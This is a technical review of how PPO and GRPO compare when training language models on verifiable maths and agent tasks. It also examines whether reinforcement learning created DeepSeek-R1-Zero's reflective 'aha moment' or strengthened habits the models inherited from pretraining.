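On maths problems scored by an answer matcher, well-tuned versions of PPO and GRPO usually reach similar accuracy. PPO tends to do better when each update uses few responses or when a task takes many steps. GRPO reaches the same accuracy with less compute when each update uses many responses. But most published comparisons are between whole training recipes, so they rarely isolate the effect of the value model.

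### The case for each algorithm

The case for GRPO is mainly practical. A PPO developer must decide how to initialise the value model, how long to pretrain it, how fast it should learn and which $\lambda$ to use. A wrong choice can make training collapse, as it did in ByteDance's runs. GRPO avoids all of these decisions. *CPGD* (2025) says developers favour methods without a value model for verifiable tasks because they need less computation. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source projects largely dropped value models after DeepSeek-R1 because of their memory use, complexity and unreliable predictions.

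GRPO still needs some tuning. When Lian varied the strength of its KL penalty, $\beta$, accuracy was highest at 0.0075 or 0.01 and much lower at 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used. Groups of four responses worked better than groups of two, but groups of eight were little better than groups of four.

*VAPO* argues that methods with a value model, such as PPO, can reach higher scores if developers manage to train that model well. A good value model gives credit to individual tokens and makes the advantages less noisy. It can also apply what it learned on one prompt to others, whereas GRPO estimates a new baseline for every prompt. PPO can therefore learn from one response per prompt.

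*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a problem with each approach on long tasks where rewards are rare. GRPO gives a decisive action the same advantage as an irrelevant one, while a value model's predictions can be heavily biased.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, but came close when $\lambda$ was 1.0. DeepSeek concluded that PPO can perform comparably, but that GRPO is more practical because it needs neither the extra tuning nor a value model.

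The experiment is stronger evidence for the practical conclusion than for a ranking of the algorithms. It covers one model on one task, with no sign of repeated runs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1.0 also removes much of the algorithmic difference between PPO and GRPO. DeepSeek did not report trying a pretrained value model or separate $\lambda$ values for the policy and value networks, changes that helped PPO at ByteDance. The experiment therefore shows that setting $\lambda$ to 1.0 nearly closes the performance gap, but not how well PPO could do with more tuning.

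### Five runs from the same base model

Three companies have trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with rule-based rewards and reported scores on AIME 2024:

| Run | Developer | Value model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with its usual settings | ByteDance | Yes | 5 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | No | 47.0 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 | StepFun | Yes | 48.1 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | ByteDance | No | 50 |
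| *VAPO*, a variant of PPO | ByteDance | Yes | 60.4 |

PPO accounts for both the lowest and the highest score, so the settings clearly matter more here than the choice between PPO and GRPO.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* used almost the simplest possible version of PPO. Its value model started as a copy of the base model with a randomly initialised output layer, so it did not inherit a reward model's tendency to score unfinished responses low. It used no KL penalty, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a separate test, training was slower and less stable with $\lambda$ at 0.95 than with $\lambda$ at 1.

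The model also scored higher than DeepSeek's on MATH-500 (92.2 against 91.6) and GPQA Diamond (55.5 against 55.0). These margins are too small to rank the algorithms, as is the 1.1-point lead on AIME 2024, which equals a third of one problem.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* stresses that its PPO run needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each step was large, with 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 responses. Over about 1,200 steps, that makes 9.8 million responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 5.3 million, with 512 in each of its 10,400 steps. If DeepSeek trained its Qwen model with the same settings as R1-Zero, the PPO run used almost twice as many responses as the Qwen run.

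The training problems also differed. StepFun collected about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems and removed those that its answer matcher could not check reliably. For the last 100 training steps, it used about 13,000 problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. A GRPO run on the same problems might have improved too. Because StepFun sampled 64 responses per prompt, its result doesn't show that PPO would work with only one.

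### What produced VAPO's lead?

*VAPO* gives the strongest evidence for PPO. It matched DAPO's score of 50 with 60% as many updates and went on to reach 60.4. Three runs peaked at 60 to 61, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the lead.

The recipe makes seven changes to PPO. Three of them improve the value model or how PPO uses it: pretraining, separate lambdas, and a $\lambda$ that depends on the length of the response. The other four would also work without a value model:

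| Change removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 without it | Already part of DAPO? |
|---|---|---|
| More room to raise a token's probability before clipping | 46 | Yes |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 | Yes |
| Extra training on the policy's own correct responses | 54 | No |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 | Yes |

The third change adds a term to the objective that directly raises the probability of every correct response the policy produces. This term doesn't require a value model, so ByteDance could have added it to DAPO. Without it, VAPO's lead over DAPO falls from 10 points to 4, which is little more than one AIME problem. The 10-point lead therefore overstates the evidence for value models, though the value model didn't necessarily contribute exactly 4 points, because the effects of such changes don't simply add up.

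The last row is better evidence for PPO, because VAPO still scored 55 with one response per prompt, above DAPO's 50. Sampling several responses per prompt also helped PPO, perhaps because the policy then learns from right and wrong answers to the same question.

ByteDance compared progress by the number of updates, which doesn't count the compute needed to train the value model. The baseline of 5 for ordinary PPO comes from a run that collapsed, so the rise from 5 to 60 reflects the repairs to PPO more than its advantage over GRPO.

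### Small tests on one model

A fairer comparison is to train the same model on the same data and change only the algorithm. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps, PPO scored 0.5665 and GRPO scored 0.5747. Accuracy made up 90% of the score and format 10%, so the gap is about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy if both models followed the format equally well. Even a test with 1,000 problems would have a larger margin of error than that.

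Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same puzzle and then tested it on other tasks. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks from a larger benchmark. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy as a percentage and the gain from each algorithm in percentage points:

| Test | Before training | Gain with PPO | Gain with GRPO | Gain with DAPO, without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
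| GSM8K | 48.4 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +4.9 |
| MATH | 23.3 | +1.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| BBH | 35.3 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +4.2 |

GRPO scores higher than PPO on three tests and lower on one, and the gap is never more than 1.1 points. DAPO leads GRPO by more than that on GSM8K, even though DAPO and GRPO both use the group average as their baseline. Differences in clipping, the KL penalty and how the objective weights long responses can therefore matter as much as whether a method uses a value model.

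Lian tuned different settings for each algorithm, varying the learning rate and entropy bonus for PPO and the group size and KL penalty for GRPO. Neither of these small tests reports repeated training runs. The puzzle also has short solutions, so a value model has less opportunity to help.

### The effect of batch size

Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO used the same update rule and the same batch size (the number of responses per update). PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled up to 16.

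The maths experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with a pass-or-fail reward, using three random seeds for each setup. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO.

The explanation they offer separates two kinds of error in an update. With a small batch, the update is mostly noise, and a value model reduces that noise. A larger batch reduces it too, but cannot remove the bias that comes from relying on inaccurate value predictions. They approximate how closely an update follows the true gradient by

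$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $\hat{g}_B$ is the estimate from a batch of $B$ responses, and the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale, $\nu$, measures how much the estimates vary, and $c$ is the value that the cosine approaches as the batch grows.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 400$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With a batch of 100 responses, PPO's cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 responses, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.91. The two cosines are equal at about 2,400 responses.

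This account also predicts that PPO should hold up better at large batch sizes if it relies less on value predictions. In the maths runs, at batch sizes of 1,024 responses and above, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on value predictions but only matched the other two versions. The formula closely matched gradients that Wei and colleagues measured in simulated control tasks. They did not measure gradients in language models, where the optimiser and other details make the link less direct.

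The results fit the larger runs reasonably well. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 8,192 responses per update and $\lambda = 1$, so one would expect a near tie with GRPO. *VAPO* used 512 responses per update, where a value model could still help. But it relied on value predictions more than any version Wei and colleagues tested, and its responses were much longer, so their maths results don't directly predict *VAPO*'s lead.

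Two features of the experiment may have favoured PPO. The value model could read the reference answer and a solution, which the policy could not see, so its predictions were probably better than usual. At the smallest batch sizes, GRPO also used groups so small that few developers would train a large model with them. A batch of four responses contained two groups of two, and at a success rate of one half, half of such groups give no signal.

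### Tasks with many turns

Pan and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found that PPO did better relative to GRPO on tasks with tools or several turns than on plain maths. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks with up to 64 turns, using hidden tests to check the outcome. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but the two were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

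PPO also needed less computation at the smaller batch sizes. With 128 attempts per update, it matched the accuracy of GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU hours instead of 342. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time, so generating fewer of them saved more time than PPO's value model added. At 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. Each setting had only one training run, so these figures are less certain than the maths results.

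In the simulated control tasks, GRPO also needed larger batches to catch up with PPO when attempts were longer. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model at a batch size of 4 when each attempt had 5 actions, 256 when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200.

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in stability, with PPO more stable than GRPO. They trained Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on Sokoban and on WebShop, a simulated shopping website. GRPO's training often collapsed suddenly, especially when the model wrote long reasoning, and changing its normalisation, KL penalty and mix of prompts did not solve the problem.

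Li and colleagues improved PPO further by treating a whole turn as one action. In ordinary PPO, the value model predicts the reward after each token, even though most tokens add one word to the text and a reply from the environment, here a website, adds a large block. In their version, the value model predicts once per turn, at the end of the environment's latest message, and every token in the language model's reply gets the same advantage. This takes no more computation than ordinary PPO.

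GRPO may still suit some tasks with many turns, despite the collapses. Li and colleagues started from the default settings of existing software, and when Wei and colleagues trained GRPO over as many as 64 turns, its final performance matched PPO's at the largest batch size.

Developers can also assign credit to separate steps without a value model. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares what happened after identical situations in different attempts. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) argues that exact matches are too rare in complex tasks and uses close matches instead. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO completed 70.3% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and the new method completed about 91%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 79.8% and about 94%. All figures are averages over three seeds. PPO's advantage on long tasks may therefore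 shrink as GRPO's variants get better at assigning credit.

Standard PPO can also be outperformed. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO with a new method that assigns credit at more than one scale. The new method scored highest on all nine measures at both model sizes. Its pass@1 lead over the strongest alternative ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 points on three search tests. On GAIA, one of those tests, its pass@3 lead reached 5.9 points with the larger model.

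### Algorithms in recent systems

Many recent systems use neither algorithm in its original form. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) keeps GRPO's group average but replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \rho_{i,t} \right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the mean is 1.001 and the product is about 2.7. If one token becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, the mean is also about 1.001. With a positive advantage and a clipping limit of 0.2 in both methods, GRPO would clip that token, while GSPO would keep training on it along with the rest of the response. With a limit below 0.001, GSPO would clip the whole response.

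In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GSPO to train a 15-billion-parameter model on maths, code, instructions, puzzles and function calls, all with rewards computed by programs. They chose GSPO because the reward applies to a whole response, so correcting each token separately adds noise. They also adopted DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and its dynamic sampling. They name Qwen3-Omni as another system trained with GSPO. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, instead limits the weight of each token's gradient without setting the gradient to zero.

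These methods change how the update uses the advantage, not where the baseline comes from, so developers can combine them with a value model. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they gave PPO and GRPO the same rule for ignoring tokens whose probability had changed too much. They took the rule partly from Hou and colleagues' method, which uses a value model and helped train GLM-5.2.

Some current systems use a value model and others don't, and Wei and colleagues see renewed interest in value models. But a method's popularity is weak evidence of how well it performs. A developer may choose GRPO or GSPO because good software for it already exists. Pardinas and colleagues also point out that even companies that release their models' weights often leave out details of the training.

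### Does the best algorithm depend on the kind of reward?

None of these comparisons covers both algorithms with both kinds of reward, so none can show whether GRPO suits rule-based rewards better than learned ones. The claim that it does rests on arguments about noise, baselines and normalisation.

In the closest experiment, Pang, Ye and colleagues (*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. They used PPO and GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and with a second reward that added a larger penalty for mistakes on questions where people often missed the error. Both rewards depended on a reference answer, so neither was a learned reward model.

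Their work does show one way the reward and the algorithm can interact. Suppose two of eight responses to a question are correct. If correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, GRPO's advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If wrong responses score −1 instead, each score's distance from the average doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the extra penalty, which is why Pang and colleagues left this division out of their main method. PPO would keep the larger penalty, because it doesn't rescale each question separately.

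Dropping the value model may not be an advantage specific to rule-based rewards, because it has also worked well with rewards learned from human feedback. *Back to Basics* trained models with learned rewards and found that plain REINFORCE, which has no value model, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across all its datasets and models. But these experiments used different models, tasks and PPO settings from the maths experiments, so comparing the size of the gains would not show which kind of reward suits methods without a value model better.

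A direct test would need prompts with checkable answers, so that a program and a learned reward model could score the same responses. Researchers would have to tune each algorithm separately for each reward, since the best $\lambda$ and KL penalty may differ. If $S$ is a trained model's accuracy on new problems, the quantity of interest is

$$(S_{\text{GRPO, rules}} - S_{\text{PPO, rules}}) - (S_{\text{GRPO, learned}} - S_{\text{PPO, learned}})$$

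A positive result would mean that GRPO gains more from rule-based rewards than PPO does. The result combines four scores, so if each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the result has a standard deviation of 2 points. That is larger than most gaps between tuned PPO and GRPO on maths. Averaging four runs of each combination, or 16 in all, would reduce it to 1 point.

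## What was the "aha moment", and did training create it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero drew attention for its reasoning as well as its scores. As training went on, the model more often questioned its own work and started again partway through a response. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and credited it to reinforcement learning. Later research suggests that training made reflection more common, but that base models could already reflect, probably because they had learned to from text in their training data.

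### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO and only rule-based rewards. Researchers call this approach zero-RL. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering, but did not prompt it to check its work or reward it specifically for doing so. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%.

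The phrase "aha moment" comes from a single response by an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the first step. The paper prints only part of the response and stops before the final answer, so the example doesn't show whether starting again helped.

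In a supplement, DeepSeek counted how often the model used ten reflective words over the whole run. Three people chose the words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total count rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. But the model hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more, in bursts, after step 8,000.

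The total is hard to interpret because responses also became much longer. Liu and colleagues gave both models 500 MATH problems and found that correct responses averaged about 620 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,970 for R1-Zero, eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per response, a five- to sevenfold rise could mean that reflective words became no more frequent relative to the length of the text. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are often used for purposes other than checking. The change in "wait" is better evidence, because a word that hardly ever appears would still be rare in responses eight times as long.

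DeepSeek described the change as sudden, as a new way of reasoning, and as the result of reinforcement learning. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, if the model already reflected on rare occasions and reinforcement learning quickly made reflection common, the increase would be sudden and caused by training, but the behavior would not be new.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an "aha moment". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a strict definition, which applies to one problem and one stage of training. All earlier versions of the model must have consistently failed on the problem, and they must rarely have changed strategy partway through a response. The current version must then do better when it changes strategy:

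$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{change of strategy}) > P(\text{correct})$$

A single transcript can't meet this definition, because testing it takes many responses to the same problem from several stages of training.

### Was the change sudden?

The sharp rise in "wait" came at about the same time as DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped then too. A response that reaches the limit usually ends without an answer and earns no accuracy reward, so a limit discourages long checks, including some that would have led to the right answer. Raising the limit lets those checks earn the reward. The model already used "wait" occasionally before step 8,200, so the new limit may have sped up a change that had already begun. With only one run, nobody can tell how the word would have spread under the old limit.

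Even a rapid rise doesn't mean the model discovered something at that moment. Suppose training increases the odds of a habit by 1% at every step, and 1 response in 1,000 shows the habit at the start. About 1% of responses show it after 230 steps, 9% after 460, half after 700 and 91% after 925. On a graph, the habit seems to start rising suddenly about halfway through, although training increased its odds at the same rate throughout.

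In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden change and didn't find one. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to work out who was who from the characters' statements, and a fixed program scored its format and its answer. Over the first 1,800 steps, words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common, without jumps. The average response grew almost linearly, from 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps. Some responses already contained self-reflection and checks by step 10.

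However, Xie and colleagues' main run used REINFORCE++ and started from an instruction-tuned model, whereas R1-Zero used GRPO and started from a base model. Ten steps of training change a model very little, so the reflection at step 10 most likely came from the starting model. When Xie and colleagues started from a base model, accuracy and rewards developed in much the same way, and response length grew even faster.

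*Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports a jump at around step 680 of its PPO run, when rewards and response length both began to rise faster. The average length of correct responses containing any of five expressions, including "wait,", "recheck" and "alternatively,", also began to rise faster. The researchers read responses from before and after this point and judged the reflection to be more pronounced afterwards. They plotted the length of the reflective responses but not their number, so the evidence for a jump in reflection depends on that reading.

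They also found that correct responses with these expressions were longer than the average response throughout training, and took this as a sign that reflection uses extra thinking time. But a longer response is more likely to contain any given word. A word that occurs on average once in 10,000 tokens will appear in 5% of 500-token responses and 39% of 5,000-token responses.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

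Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection was new by running DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's prompt. The base model already produced reflective responses to the MATH problems. In one it wrote "Aha!" before trying an identity, and in another it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Liu and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if two methods agreed. One method searched for 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and the other had GPT-4o-mini read the response. Each method makes mistakes by itself. For example, a search for "check again" also finds responses that only try one number after another. The researchers left "wait" off their list because it produced too many false matches, so their counts don't show how often the base model used "wait", the word DeepSeek had highlighted.

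The counts are better evidence that base models can reflect than of how often they do, because a problem counted if at least one of its eight responses showed reflection. If 5% of responses were reflective, about 34% of problems would count. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which fits DeepSeek's claim that reflection grew during training.

Nearly all the other base models Liu and colleagues tested reflected too, though in different words. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen models used "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which did not appear in responses from DeepSeek's. The researchers suspect these differences come from pretraining data.

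DeepSeek's own account of its data also suggests this. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books, including a lot of maths and code, and says this exposed the model to many reasoning traces, which are texts where a person or a model works through a problem step by step. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. According to DeepSeek, pretraining enables the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then finds and improves the ones that work.

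A habit can be very rare in the base model and still appear often enough for training to strengthen it. At 512 responses per step, a habit that appeared in 1 of every 1,000 R1-Zero responses would have appeared about 200 times in the first 400 steps. The base model could therefore already have learned to use "wait" before this training, even though DeepSeek found that the word was almost absent early on.

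### Where models get the word "wait"

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the origin of "wait", the best-known reflection marker (a word that signals reconsideration). Kou and colleagues sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from open models at different stages of training and counted the word in all its spellings. They treated it as nearly absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000.

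One study examined 18 zero-RL runs whose base models lacked the word "wait". The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. The models did not start using "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" instead. By contrast, 13 of 14 models whose bases lacked the word began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, at a median rate of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens.

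The table gives some of the individual results. The last three rows are for models whose training data had included reasoning traces.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL with PPO | 10.8 | 91.4 | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL with GRPO | 16.9 | 76.0 | below 0.01 | 0 |
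| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL with GRPO | 21.4 | 75.8 | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL with GRPO | 41.2 | 84.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL with GRPO | 71.2 | 79.0 | below 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3 | 84.9 | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8 | 76.4 | 4.95 | 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. If its developers saw more reflection after step 680, the model must have expressed most of it without that word.

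The gains in accuracy overstate how much mathematics these models learned. Kou and colleagues note that the base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored only 10.8% partly because of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with R1-Zero's prompt and 69.0% with the question alone. A model can therefore raise its score a lot just by learning to respond properly to the prompt. The trained models also didn't need the word "wait" to score well, since they solved most MATH-500 problems without using it.

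### The exception among the 18 runs

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only zero-RL model that started using "wait" after training from a base model that almost never used it. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model would write it about 126 times in the same amount of text. Most of the trained model's uses opened a sentence in which it corrected itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Its rate varied from 0.14 to 0.37 per 1,000 tokens when Kou and colleagues changed how they sampled the responses, but it never fell below their threshold.

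They suspect that the base model already had the habit in latent form. Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with a larger share of science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data, but it isn't clear whether that data included reasoning traces. Neither the base model nor the General-Reasoner recipe can be the whole explanation. The rate only reached 0.03 when Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own GRPO recipe, and it stayed at 0.04 in a larger Qwen3 model trained with the General-Reasoner recipe. That recipe used a model-based verifier for both model sizes, so the kind of reward doesn't explain the difference between them.

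The exception also shows that reinforcement learning can make a rare word much more common. Training probably made "wait" tens or hundreds of times more frequent, though the exact factor is uncertain because the base model wrote the word only once. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero almost never used "wait" at first but used it often later, which could reflect a similar process on a larger scale.

### From reasoning traces to "wait" in OLMo-3

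OLMo-3 is useful for this question because the Allen Institute for AI released versions of the model from every stage of its training. After general pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" no more than 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, in which the model continued to learn from text but with a more selective set of data that included reasoning traces. At this point, 89% of the instances already opened a sentence, as they do when a model interrupts itself.

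Reinforcement learning later increased the use of "wait". In the released zero-RL run, the word's rate climbed from about 5 to a peak of 17 at step 1,900, and one solution contained 36 instances. The share written as "Wait," or "wait," fell from 89% to 38%, as the model increasingly wrote phrases such as "Wait no". Some of the increase may be unhelpful repetition. When Kou and colleagues made the sampling less random, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

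Reinforcement learning does not always make a model use an inherited word much more often. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, and the rate ended at 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times in the released run. When developers fine-tuned OLMo-3 on reasoning traces and preferences before applying reinforcement learning, the rate rose only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.5.

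Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't use the word once in 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they raised the length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192, so the limit probably wasn't the cause, even though nearly half the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the lower limit and received no reward. The fine-tuning examples used "Wait," only as a way to open sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that training removes helpful checks.

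To see whether "wait" had a function in OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues gave the model the start of a solution and let it continue. One copy was correct, and another contained an arithmetic error that they had inserted. They recorded how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| After an inserted error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| After correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |

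A standard measure of how well a signal separates two situations is

$$d' = z(\text{rate after an error}) - z(\text{rate after correct steps})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if the word is equally common in both situations. For OLMo-3 it rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The base model already used "wait" more often after errors, and reinforcement learning strengthened this link, although the model also interrupted correct work more often. The test covers only the kind of arithmetic error that Kou and colleagues inserted.

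The study leaves open whether R1-Zero's training followed the same course. The models it compares differ in their data and training methods as well as in their use of "wait", and it links the word's appearance to a stage of training but not to particular documents. Its reinforcement learning runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. Kou and colleagues cite a 2026 project that applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model, but they did not measure training at that scale themselves. For R1-Zero, the most direct evidence is still the "Wait" that Liu and colleagues found in a response from its base model.

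### Checking without saying "wait"

A model can check its work without using a particular word, so a study of one word can miss changes in behaviour. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour more directly. It applied zero-RL with GRPO to ten base models, using about 8,000 maths problems for each and a pass-or-fail reward. GPT-4o then labelled the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, for behaviours such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a failed approach).

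In Mistral-Small-24B, these two behaviours rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. After training, the model would substitute a solution back into the original expression, find that it didn't fit, and try another. Verification also rose three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models hardly changed, because they often checked their work before training.

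The *SimpleRL-Zoo* version of Mistral-Small-24B is also one of the 17 models in which Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of "wait". On these measurements, reinforcement learning made checking much more common without introducing "wait", its best-known marker, so counting markers would not have shown the change. Zeng and colleagues had decided against using keywords because they found that keywords correlate only weakly with behaviour such as verification.

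Labels from a language model can also be wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 and compared the labels with those of two language models. After adjusting for how they had selected the sentences, they estimated from the expert labels that the share of sentences revising earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during zero-RL. One language model's labels showed a similar rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had labeled many of the base model's ordinary sentences as revisions. This kind of error would not explain the result for Mistral, where GPT-4o found almost no checking at the start. However, longer responses have more room for at least one check, so part of the rise may come from length.

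Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model needs behaviours such as verification and backtracking before reinforcement learning starts. They used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown. One puzzle asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and after 250 steps it solved about 60% of puzzles, compared with 30% for Llama. Before training, the Qwen base model already used verification and backtracking far more often than Llama.

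Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama different kinds of preparation before the same reinforcement learning:

| Preparation | Llama's result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking and other useful behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| The same behaviours, but only in solutions with wrong answers | As good as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length as the solutions | 30–35% |
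| Maths texts rich in these behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Maths texts with few of them | Limited improvement |

Gandhi and colleagues chose how to prepare Llama for reinforcement learning, so their result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models. The examples with wrong answers helped because they showed Llama how to search and check, and reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts that succeeded. When the examples included all four behaviours the researchers studied, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened working backwards from the target and splitting a problem into smaller goals.

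Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model may need to show certain behaviours before training to benefit from longer reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* suggests a less strict condition, since Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B increased their checking from low levels without any preparation. These models were larger than those Gandhi and colleagues studied, and they trained on maths problems instead of a number puzzle. A model with a low rate of checking in a sample of responses may still check its work sometimes, and training can reinforce even occasional successes.

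The number of reflective words can also fall while a model continues to search. Early in training, Qwen's answers to Countdown problems included comments on failed attempts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later, the model tried one combination after another until it found the solution, without these comments.

### Do PPO and GRPO produce different amounts of reflection?

None of these studies trained the same base model with both PPO and GRPO and then compared how much each version reflected. Gandhi and colleagues informally tried other algorithms and saw similar performance, but chose PPO because it was stable under more settings. Xie and colleagues compared the algorithms on their logic puzzles and found that PPO reached the highest accuracy and GRPO the lowest. The comparison also covered reward and speed, but not the use of reflective words.

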